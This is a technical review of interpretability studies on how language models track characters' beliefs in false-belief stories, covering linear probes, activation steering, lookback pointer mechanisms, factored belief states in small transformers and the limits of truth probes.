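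The random tokens and "In the end" are better evidence of brittleness, since neither changes what Noor believes when the story finishes. But Bortoletto and colleagues do not specify whether they fitted new probes for each wording. If they did, the information became harder to decode, but if they reused the original probes, the model may have encoded the same information along a different direction.

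The original wording is also uncertain. A diagram of the experiment shows the statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", but the example prompts have the form "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". With the second form, a model that represents whether the sentence is true will also encode the protagonist label, so a probe could predict that label by detecting truth in general.

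### Steering without a trained probe

Zhu and colleagues' steering method requires a probe for every attention head, which would mean 5,120 probes for Llama-2-70B. Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler method called *contrastive activation addition*. They gave the model each of N training stories with the right answer and again with the wrong answer, then averaged the difference between the activations. For layer l,

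v_l = (1/N) Σ [a_l(story, right answer) − a_l(story, wrong answer)].

They multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it at every token after the prompt. They took the vectors from the Forward Belief task but also tested them on the other two BigToM tasks. The table gives the percentage of stories for which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly, before and after steering.

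| Model | Forward Belief | Forward Action | Backward Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55 → 57 | 37 → 53 | 55 → 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35 → 66 | 37 → 55 | 33 → 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 → 91 | 38 → 54 | 31 → 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 → 95 | 48 → 73 | 32 → 83 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 → 89 | 52 → 60 | 52 → 80 |

The rise from 47% to 91% in Llama-2-13B-chat is hard to explain as a shifted bias. The added vector is the same for every story, so it can't carry information about which answer is right for a particular one. To answer both versions of so many stories correctly, the steered model must have used what the character saw. The older method raised the same score only to 59%.

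The smallest model's gain is much less impressive. Without steering, Llama-2-7B scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, as we would expect if it always chose the same option. Steering raised its score to 54%, but always choosing the other option would give 56%, so the gain need not involve any reasoning about beliefs.

Some of the gains are probably somewhat inflated. Bortoletto and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each score, and they describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have chosen these settings on the test stories. Their check for side effects is also doubtful. They report that steering improved answers about stories in which nothing relevant changes, such as one where a musician starts playing while Noor works. But the scores and settings for all twelve models are identical to those for ordinary true-belief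 stories, so the table may be a copy of the true-belief results.

Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as a direction for taking another agent's perspective, but it could instead be a direction for correct answers in general or for answers of a particular form. Most of the larger models improved more on Backward Belief than on Forward Action. The answer options in Backward Belief describe beliefs, as they do in Forward Belief, while those in Forward Action describe actions. The vector also comes from answers rather than from the probes, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probes decoded.

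Chulo and Joshi (2025) applied the same method to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*. Accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Steering corrected 217 answers, so it must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong. They tested no true-belief questions, so the gain could come from better reasoning or from a push towards the character's earlier belief.

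### Belief tracking or word statistics?

Models might also pass these tests by using patterns in how people write. In stories where someone leaves the room and an object is then moved, the object's old location probably often follows the words "he looks in the". A model could learn this association without representing anyone's belief.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Sean Trott and colleagues measured how sensitive 41 models from five families are to what a character knows. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, a total of 192 passages. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The versions vary whether David is present for the move, whether the last sentence says that he "thinks" the wine is somewhere or "looks for" it, and which location is mentioned first and which last. Because the order varies and every passage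 mentions each location twice, a model can't succeed by always choosing the location mentioned first, last or most often.

For each passage they calculated

log odds = log p(old location) − log p(new location),

where p is the probability that the model gives to that location as the next word. The result should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character was present, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 8 percentage points. Seven more models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

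Trott and colleagues found that fine-tuning made no significant difference once they accounted for model size, whereas Bortoletto and colleagues found that it raised probe scores considerably. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast fits the suggestion that fine-tuning's effect is partly to change when a model computes a belief.

They then tested whether word statistics could explain how people answer. They predicted people's responses from each model's log odds, then checked whether the prediction improved when they also included the character's presence or absence. It did for every model, so the patterns these models have learned do not fully account for human performance.

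Word statistics did explain a smaller effect. Both people and models favoured the old location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", perhaps because writers tend to use "thinks" when the belief is doubtful or wrong. The effect was about as large in people as in the typical model. The words "Noor believes" in a prompt may therefore make a model more likely to attribute a false belief to Noor, regardless of what she saw.

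These findings do not settle how models succeed when they do. Any representation of beliefs that a language model learns from text is statistical in some sense, so the narrower question is whether the probes detect such a representation or a shortcut.

Probes that work with few principal components are unlikely to have memorised the labels. No single cue can explain protagonist scores above 75%, but a combination of cues could. BigToM usually marks a character's ignorance with a sentence such as "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk". A model could detect the "not", check whether the statement matches the old or new contents of the pitcher, and combine the two. This would produce the correct label even if the model represented nothing about Noor's mind.

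Neither of Bortoletto and colleagues' controls tests whether the probe relies on the word "not", and all their experiments use BigToM. A better test would keep the sentence saying that Noor did not see the swap, but have the coworker tell her about it afterwards. A probe that relies on the "not" instead of tracking her belief would then give the wrong answer.

### Newer models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have probed a reasoning-trained model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers) for representations of characters' beliefs. Studies that give these models false-belief tasks examine only their answers. The largest model probed for these representations appears to be Llama-2-70B, released in 2023. Steele and colleagues' interventions, from July 2026, used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

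Representations of other people's beliefs may not always form in the middle layers. *CoSToM* (2026) probed Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models on conversations in which people negotiate or try to persuade each other, and found that information about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions was concentrated in the first few layers. Speakers in such conversations often say what they want, whereas a model has to infer Noor's false belief, so this result and the middle-layer result may concern different kinds of information.

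Probing works on reasoning-trained models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice exam questions. On one general-knowledge exam, the probes did much better than chance before the model had started to reason. On a harder science exam, their accuracy rose much more gradually as the model reasoned. A similar study of characters' beliefs would need to record activations before the written reasoning begins. Once the model has written that Noor did not see the swap and still expects oat milk, a probe could succeed by detecting those words.

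## How does a transformer keep several agents' beliefs apart?

A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about what Noor believes, but not how the model keeps her belief separate from her coworker's. Researchers have described two ways in which a *transformer*, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, can keep agents' beliefs apart. In a large language model that reads short stories, they found something like an index. The model marks each character by order of appearance and uses the mark to look up what that character knows. In small transformers trained on the output of interacting automata, they found a set of directions in the residual stream for each automaton.

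### A story about two drinks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 80 layers. They needed stories in which they could change one detail at a time, but stories in the BigToM dataset often become incoherent when edited. In one, opening a gate releases floodwater, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays closed. The researchers therefore wrote a simpler dataset, CausalToM, by filling four templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states.

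In one of these stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only by acting or by watching someone act, and that the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. The right answer is "coffee" when the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is asked what she believes the bottle contains.

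Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives every character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, a pattern in its activations that marks the word as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer get the ID for "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee get the ID for "second". The IDs depend on order of appearance rather than on names, so Carla would get the ID for "first" if her sentence came first.

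The table shows how the model processes the question about Carla and the cup. The end of the prompt is the colon after "Answer", where the model produces its reply.

| Layers | Position | What the activations carry |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" in the story | Their ordering IDs: second character, second container |
| 33–38 | "coffee" in the story | Copies of both IDs, next to the ID for "second drink" |
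| By 34 | End of the prompt | The IDs of the character and container in the question |
| 34–52 | End of the prompt | The ID of the answer: second drink |
| 52–56 | End of the prompt | The model exchanges this ID for the word "coffee" |

### Pointers and addresses

Prakash and colleagues call the repeated step in this process a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID. It stores one copy, the *address*, at an earlier word, alongside content it may need later, the *payload*. It moves the other copy, the *pointer*, to a later word. An attention head there finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the payload.

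The model answers the question about Carla with two lookbacks in a row. In the *binding lookback*, the pointer is the pair of IDs for Carla and the cup, the matching address is at the word "coffee", and the payload is the ID for "second drink". In the *answer lookback*, this ID becomes the pointer, and the payload is the word "coffee" itself. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they read text in order, and so process a story before any later question about it. Labelling the story's contents lets them retrieve whichever details the question requires.

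Attention heads are well suited to this kind of matching. A head at a later position t compares itself with each earlier position s by computing

score = (W_Q r_t) · (W_K r_s) / √d,

where r_t and r_s are the residual streams at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training, and d is the size of the vectors they produce. The head gives each earlier position a weight proportional to exp(score), so a good match gets nearly all the weight. The head then copies information from the positions in proportion to their weights.

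A simplified example shows why the address needs both IDs. Suppose each address has four entries, for Bob, Carla, the bottle and the cup. The address at "beer" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the address at "coffee" is (0, 1, 0, 1). A question about Carla and the cup creates the pointer (0, 1, 0, 1), which scores 0 against "beer" and 2 against "coffee". If the head multiplies these scores by 3 before taking exponentials, the ratio of the weights is e⁰ to e⁶, or about 1 to 403, and the head reads almost entirely from "coffee". A question about Carla and the bottle creates the pointer (0, 1, 1, 0), which scores 1 against each drink and fully matches neither, and here the model should answer "unknown". When Prakash and colleagues changed the character's ID so that the pair did match, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to a drink.

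### A patch that produces a third answer

The best evidence for this account comes from patching. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on an original story and on a *counterfactual* story, an altered version of the first, then patched a vector from the counterfactual run into the same layer and position of the original run. Here is a pair of stories of the kind they used:

| | Original story | Counterfactual story |
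|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Bob fills the bottle with beer | Carla fills the cup with tea |
| Second sentence | Carla fills the cup with coffee | Bob fills the bottle with another new drink |
| Question | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
| Correct answer | Coffee | Tea |

After layer 56, patching the vector at the end of the prompt made the model answer "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. By then the vector already contains the counterfactual answer, so the patch just copies that answer into the other run.

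Patching the same position between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer". The lookback account predicts this answer, although it is wrong in both stories and the word does not appear in the counterfactual one. At these layers, the vector from the counterfactual run contains the ID for "first drink", because Carla's drink comes first in that story, but does not yet contain the word "tea". After the patch, the later layers use this ID to look up a drink in the original story, where the first drink is Bob's beer.

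The odd answer rules out several other explanations. If the vector had carried the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". If it had carried something like "whatever Carla put in the cup", the model would have looked this up in the original story and answered "coffee". Random damage to the computation would not have produced the same wrong drink so consistently. So by layer 34, the end of the prompt seems to identify the answer by its place in the order of drinks, and no longer as Carla's.

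Replacing an entire vector moves everything in it, so Prakash and colleagues also patched only some of its directions. The patched vector was

h_new = P h_c + (I − P) h_o,

where h_o comes from the original run and h_c from the counterfactual run. The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. They chose the directions by training a filter on 80 pairs of stories to favour the answer that their account predicts, and validated it on another 80. Replacing the full vector, which requires no such search, produced the same result.

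### Locating the labels

To test whether the address is at the word "coffee", Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual story with the two sentences swapped, so that coffee is the first drink instead of the second. They replaced the vector at "coffee" with the vector from "coffee" in the other story, and did the same at "beer". The words stayed the same, so the patch could change only the information attached to them. Patching between layers 33 and 38 flipped the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer", as expected if the patch had exchanged the two drinks' addresses.

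Prakash and colleagues also tested the IDs at the characters and containers. The model copies these IDs both to the drinks, as addresses, and to the question, as pointers. If a patch changes the IDs at the source, both copies should change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same. As a control, they made this patch alone and found little effect. They then repeated it while holding the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that the pointer changed but the addresses did not. In layers 20 to 34, this made the model give the other drink.

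### When one character can watch another

So far, neither character has seen what the other did. A second version of the stories adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, although he never touched it.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model marks the sentence about who can see whom with a *visibility ID*, and that later words carry a pointer to this ID, which the model uses to retrieve information about the character being watched. To test this, they took stories in which the right answer was "unknown" and patched in activations from versions in which the character could see the other character. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and the end of the prompt changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch alone changed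 the answer, but patching both together changed it from layer 10 onwards.

They interpret the gap as the stage at which the model matches pointer with address, since changing only one would break the match. But gradual copying over several layers could leave a similar gap, because half the information would already have moved. What the visibility lookback retrieves is also uncertain. When they blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier parts of the story, the patch became less effective, and they speculate that the payload is Carla's ordering ID. If so, the model works out what Bob knows about the cup by following a reference to Carla, rather than by keeping a complete list of Bob's beliefs.

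### How widely the lookback account applies

Of the 15 models Prakash and colleagues tested, only three scored above 80% both when nobody could see anyone and when the text described who could see whom. One of them, Llama-3-70B, answered 95% of the questions correctly in the first condition and 92% in the second. Patching gave similar results in the other two, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although the researchers patched only whole vectors in these models. All the patching experiments used stories for which the model already answered correctly, so they show how these models succeed but not what goes wrong in the others.

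A more serious limit is that the stories are simple. In the example stories, nobody changes the contents of a container after it has been filled, so a character may lack a belief about the contents but never holds a false one. A model can answer many of these questions by retrieving who put what where. Prakash and colleagues built on earlier work that found similar labels when models match ordinary objects with their properties. The lookback mechanism may therefore be a general retrieval method that models also use for beliefs.

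BigToM includes false beliefs, and the researchers found preliminary signs of the same mechanism there. In a story like Noor's, the right answer was "almond milk", the second of the two contents. When they patched in a vector between layers 33 and 51 from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first option, the model switched to "oat milk", the first of the two milks. The two stories share almost no content, which suggests that the vector encoded the answer's place in the order rather than a particular word or sentence position. However, the directions that encoded this order in BigToM were very different from those in CausalToM. A model may follow the same steps for many kinds of story without using the same directions, which would make it hard to find one direction for "belief" that works everywhere.

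The task is also harder with more characters. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could answer when no character watched another, but none did so consistently when the text described who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues therefore ran patching experiments only on the simpler version, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found the same two lookbacks.

A model can also track one character's beliefs well and another's badly. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo-2 13B, an open model, could report where an object was and where the main character believed it was, but struggled to report what the other character believed or even who had first moved the object. Knowing who moved the object should be essential to working out who knows where it is, so the model may reach some correct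 answers about the main character in some other way.

Models fail in a different way on questions about beliefs within beliefs, often answering a shorter question that stops at an earlier character. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) examined direct answers from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B to questions of the form "What does A think B thinks C thinks D believes?" Among the wrong answers, 75% of Gemma's and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter question of this kind. When the models answered the full question correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled it made the right answer at least 160,000 times less likely. When they answered a shorter question instead, the paragraph that settled that question usually mattered most. In these errors, the models were therefore retrieving evidence for the wrong perspective, as we might expect if they look beliefs up and sometimes use the wrong pointer.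 Accuracy on a set of questions designed to resist shortcuts rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen when the models only recorded each character's perspective and a separate solver worked through the nested question.

### Beliefs as probabilities

The lookback experiments started with a trained language model and worked out how it answered. In another line of work, researchers first calculate what an ideal observer would need to know to predict a sequence, then check whether a trained transformer stores that information.

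Suppose a machine has three hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and may change state, with probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can never be sure of the state. The best summary of what the observer has learned is a list of the probabilities of each state, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Researchers call this list a *belief state*, and the observer updates it by Bayes' rule after every symbol.

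A belief state is an observer's estimate of a machine's hidden state, which is a different sense of "belief" from the one in Sally's story. The estimate would include Sally's belief only if her belief were part of that hidden state.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so two of them determine the third, and every possible belief state is a point in a triangle. For some machines, the belief states that occur form a fractal, an intricate repeating pattern. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer to predict the symbols of one such machine, giving it only symbols and no states or probabilities. A two-dimensional projection of the transformer's final activations closely matched the predicted fractal.

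### Why two agents need a sum and not a product

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this work to machines that respond to each other. They model an agent as an automaton that receives a symbol, emits another and updates its hidden memory. Two such agents form a loop in which each one's output is the other's input. The transformer reads the symbols that pass in both directions and learns to predict the next ones.

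Ehrlich and colleagues proved that if an observer's beliefs about two agents start out unrelated and the observer sees every symbol, the probability of any combination of the agents' hidden states is always the product of two separate probabilities, one for each agent. The observer therefore doesn't need a probability for every combination.

In a small example, agents T and U are each in one of two hidden states, A or B, and never switch. The observer starts with a probability of 0.8 that T is in state A and 0.3 that U is in state A. T then emits a symbol that has probability 0.1 in state A and 0.4 in state B. U emits a symbol that has probability 0.7 in state A and 0.1 in state B. For T, the observer multiplies 0.8 by 0.1 and 0.2 by 0.4, gets 0.08 in both cases, and concludes that the two states are equally likely. For U, the results are 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so state A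 now has a probability of 0.75.

An observer who tracked every combination would get the same answer with more work:

| State of T | State of U | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| A | B | 0.56 | 0.125 |
| B | A | 0.06 | 0.375 |
| B | B | 0.14 | 0.125 |

Every number in the last column is the product of two separate beliefs. For instance, 0.375 is 0.5 × 0.75. In a real loop, the probability of each symbol also depends on what the agent has just received, but the observer has seen that too, so the calculation still splits into two parts.

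The table has four probabilities that add up to 1, so storing it takes three numbers. Storing the separate beliefs takes two, one for each agent. The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. If N unconnected machines have three hidden states each, the full table takes 3^N − 1 numbers and the separate beliefs take 2N. For five machines, the full table takes 242 numbers and the separate beliefs take 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent machines whose outputs they merged into single symbols, so nothing in the data marked the separate machines. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 they would expect from a network that stored the full table. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions behaved similarly, so a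 lack of space does not explain the compact arrangement.

Beliefs about interacting agents take slightly more numbers to represent, because the observer must also track the symbol that one agent sends to the other. In Ehrlich and colleagues' main experiment, T has three hidden states, U has two, and U can send two different symbols. U's part of the belief therefore covers 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of state and symbol. The separate beliefs take (3 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 5 numbers, while the full table takes 3 × 4 − 1 = 11.

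The same rule reduces the number of dimensions much more in a game of "telephone", in which several agents pass symbols around a circle. Each agent's part takes 8 numbers, so three agents need 24 if their beliefs are kept separate and 728 if they are combined in one full table. With three to five agents, the trained networks needed about as many dimensions as the separate beliefs, far fewer than the full table.

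### What the networks stored

Ehrlich and colleagues used small transformers with four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers. They fitted linear probes to the final activations to recover the ideal observer's belief about each agent. By the end of training, the probes accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in those beliefs (R² ≥ 0.992).

This figure needs a baseline, because the most recent symbol alone carries a good deal of information about an agent's state. When the researchers swapped the two agents' roles, probes on even an untrained network reached an R² of at least 0.83. Training reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280. Probes for beliefs from other, shuffled sequences recovered essentially nothing.

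To test whether the networks use these representations, the researchers patched one agent's belief at a time. They first estimated how each belief contributes to the final activation h:

h ≈ c + E_T b_T + E_U b_U.

The vectors b_T and b_U are the beliefs about the two agents, the matrices E_T and E_U convert them into activations, and c is a constant. To replace the belief about T with a belief b′_T from another sequence, they added E_T(b′_T − b_T) to the activation and left U's part unchanged. They then compared the network's prediction with what an ideal observer would predict from the new belief about T and the old belief about U.

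They measured success as

gap closed = 1 − D(patched, target) / D(unpatched, target),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. A score of 0% means that the patch did nothing useful, and 100% means that it produced exactly the target prediction. The patches closed about 98% of the gap. When the researchers moved a belief only part of the way towards its replacement, the predictions also moved part of the way, so the network had not just memorised a set of beliefs and answers.

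They report that the patch worked much less well when they built it by reversing the probes, using the same directions to write beliefs as to read them. They attribute this to probes sometimes picking up faint copies of a belief that have little effect on the output. Sharma and colleagues found the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses when they studied models that match brackets.

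### Where the separation breaks down

The patches failed for loops that included one particular automaton, called the "simple nonunifilar source" or *sns*, which has two hidden states. The main experiment had paired *mess3*, a three-state automaton, with a different two-state one. When the researchers paired mess3 with sns instead, the results depended on which agent went first:

| Agent that goes first | Belief patched | Gap closed |
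|---|---|---|
| mess3 | mess3 | 74% |
| mess3 | sns | 90% |
| sns | sns | 69% |
| sns | mess3 | −41% |

The negative score means the patched prediction was 1.41 times as far from the target as the unpatched prediction. In every other loop, patches closed at least 96% of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the two agents' beliefs share some directions, so editing one damages the other. When the researchers removed the part of the patch that overlapped with the directions for sns, the score rose from −41% to 14%. But the overlap was substantial in all the loops, including those where patching worked well, so it cannot explain why only these loops failed. Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause open. The overlap also means that the "separate subspaces" in which the networks store beliefs are only partly separate.

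All the patches were applied after the last layer, so they test how the network turns its beliefs into a prediction, but not whether earlier layers update each agent's belief separately. Shai and colleagues add a related caution about their own machines. Each belief corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for that machine's next symbol, so a representation of the belief is hard to tell apart from a representation of the prediction.

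The mathematical result also depends on the observer seeing everything that passes between the agents. Ehrlich and colleagues tested what happens when the observer misses part of the exchange, using two agents with five hidden states each. An ideal observer needed 8 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in its beliefs when it saw the full exchange, and 22 when it saw only one agent's symbols, even though it then had less to keep track of. Transformers showed the same pattern, averaging 16 dimensions for the full exchange and 27 or 28 for one side of it.

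Hidden messages cause this increase because they make the agents' states depend on each other. Suppose we know that Bob and Carla talked in private but not what they said. If we learn that Bob knows a secret, it becomes more likely that Carla knows it too. Two separate records would lose this connection. Most stories leave conversations out, so a language model that reads them may not be able to separate its information about the characters as neatly as these small networks do.

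Ehrlich and colleagues showed that any sequence of paired symbols can be described as the output of two automata in a loop, so a successful division does not prove that the data came from two agents. Some of these descriptions are more compact than others, and it is not known which one a transformer will learn when several are available.

### Comparing pointers with subspaces

In Llama-3-70B, Bob's drink and Carla's drink carry labels of the same kind, and the model finds the right drink by comparing labels. A third character in a story needs only a new value of the ordering ID. In the small transformers, the belief about each agent has its own directions, which identify the agent, so each new agent in the game of telephone needs eight more dimensions.

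Pointers and subspaces also differ in what an intervention can do. Changing a pointer makes the model retrieve something already in the story, which is why Prakash and colleagues' patch produced "beer". Writing to an agent's subspace can install any belief, including one halfway between two others. An error in a pointer should therefore attribute one character's belief to another, as in the nested questions, while interference between subspaces should distort a belief by degrees.

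The difference may come from the tasks. The small transformers have to predict what every agent does at every step, so keeping all the beliefs up to date helps them. A model that reads about Bob and Carla gets only one question, at the end, and can work out the answer then. A large language model could use both methods, but the evidence for separate subspaces comes only from small networks trained on artificial sequences. Ehrlich and colleagues say the crucial next step is to look for such beliefs in ordinary language models, where nobody can calculate the right answer in advance.

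Steele and colleagues found an arrangement closer to the lookback account in language models with 7 billion parameters. The models hold believed and actual colours in one shared store and distinguish them when processing the question. One set of directions, which the researchers call *routers*, selects what a character believes, and another, nearly perpendicular set selects what is true. They also found that a lookback is only one way to fill the shared store. The model can store "blue" directly if the text states that Anna believes the cup is blue, but it has to infer her belief if the text describes only what she saw. When the model had to infer the belief, changing whom Anna saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. In the base models, directions fitted to one kind of belief, stated or inferred, controlled the other at 74% to 97% of full strength, so the model seems to represent both kinds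 in largely the same way.

None of these mechanisms includes a slot for the model itself. Llama-3-70B assigns ordering IDs to the characters in the story but not to the reader. In the small transformers, each subspace concerns one of the automata, and all the beliefs are the observer's own estimates, so labeling some of them "mine" would not distinguish them from the rest. The closest candidate is Steele and colleagues' router for reality, but it selects what the text presents as true, even if the text is fiction.

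## Is the all-knowing reader's belief the model's own?

Zhu and colleagues treated the oracle label as a measure of the model's own beliefs, and concluded from their probes that the model represents "its own belief status" given everything in the story. But the oracle label records only what is true in the story. A reader can keep track of that without believing it, just as someone who has finished a detective novel can name the murderer without thinking that anybody died.

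Noor's story can't separate the two readings, because there are no facts about her pitcher outside the story that could conflict with it. The oracle label is the same whether a model takes the story as fact or as fiction.

### A story that contradicts the world

A better test needs a story whose facts conflict with something the model has learned elsewhere, such as the earlier story in which thieves move the Eiffel Tower from Rome to Madrid while Marta is asleep.

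| Statement | True in the story | Believed by Marta | True in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Madrid | Yes | No | No |
| The tower is in Rome | No | Yes | No |
| The tower is in Paris | No | No | Yes |

Each statement is true from exactly one point of view. A researcher could fit an oracle probe on ordinary stories and then apply it to this one. If the probe labels the Madrid statement true, it tracks the story. If it labels the Paris statement true, it tracks something the story did not overwrite, which is a better candidate for the model's own belief.

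Neither result would be conclusive, because a probe that favours Madrid could miss "Paris" stored along a different direction, and one that favours Paris may reflect how often "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" occur together in the training text. The existing evidence leans towards Madrid, since the directions that Steele and colleagues found for selecting reality pick out whatever the text presents as true, even in fiction.

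### Probes trained on facts about the world

Researchers train truth probes on statements about the real world, with no story or characters, so these probes seem to measure the model's own belief more directly.

Azaria and Mitchell built early truth probes in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They ran each statement through a model, recorded an activation near the end of the sentence, and trained a probe to predict whether the statement was true. They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning about animals alone. Their probes were small neural networks, but most later ones are linear.

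Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and got accuracies between 69% and 97%. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the probes' accuracy for scientific facts.

| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, other negations in training |
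|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

The training data for the last column included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. The probes were therefore trained on the positive version of every test sentence, but they still did only slightly better than chance.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify each negated sentence the same way as its original, and would be right only about 18% of the time. The probes did better than that, so they were not simply ignoring the negation, but they did not track truth in general either.

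Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data can fix this failure. Their deeper objection is that many other properties coincide with truth in any dataset that people can label with confidence. They list over ten, including "believed by most Westerners", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". These three are all beliefs attributed to other people, so a truth probe could score perfectly by tracking what others believe.

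Some of these alternatives are easy to exclude. For example, researchers can use popular misconceptions to separate what is true from what most people think. But to separate truth from expert opinion, they would need true statements that experts reject, and nobody can label those reliably.

Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. They imagine a forecaster who predicts stock prices only by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks. Similarly, a probe can use information in the activations to produce correct answers that have no effect on what the model does.

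### Probes trained without labels

In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a way to avoid labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If p⁺ is the probe's output for a statement and p⁻ its output for the negation, training minimises the average of

L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 but still give a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001.

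The method's weakness is that its formula contains no information about which statements are true. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30B, the probes reached a very low loss but classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for positive sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the formula almost perfectly.

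The same argument works for any yes-or-no property that flips between a statement and its negation. Suppose a character called Alice has an opinion about every statement in the data. A probe that outputs 1 when Alice agrees and 0 when she disagrees always has p⁺ + p⁻ = 1 and min(p⁺, p⁻) = 0. Its loss is therefore zero, so the formula cannot distinguish Alice's opinion from the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and showed that the problem arises in practice. When truth was not the most prominent feature of the activations, unsupervised probes failed to recover the model's knowledge and could pick up a character's opinion instead. A researcher looking for the model's own belief would then have found a belief that the model attributed to the character.

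### When the text contradicts what the model has learned

If a truth probe measures the model's own belief, its output should respond to evidence but not to every claim in the text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They compared a probe's output for a statement alone with its output for the same statement after a related premise.

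In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The text may affirm or deny the premise that December falls in New York's winter. If the text denies it, a model could accept the denial and become less confident in the answer "December", or it could ignore the denial and rely on its own view of the premise.

Suppose the probe gives "December" a probability of 0.6 with no premise and 0.8 when the text affirms the premise, a difference of 0.2. If the text then denies the premise, a probe that follows the text should give 0.6 or less, and a probe that reflects the model's own view should still give 0.8. Schouten and colleagues measured how far the output departed from each pattern and divided by the original difference. Any probe that responds to the premise has an error on at least one pattern. For example, an output of 0.8 has an error of 1 on the first pattern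 and 0 on the second, while an output of 0.5 has errors of 0 and 1.5.

They found that the probes generally responded to context, but that irrelevant premises, either on other topics or made of random characters, often changed their outputs too. The errors varied with the layer, the model and the data, so there is no general answer to whether such a probe follows the text or the model's own view.

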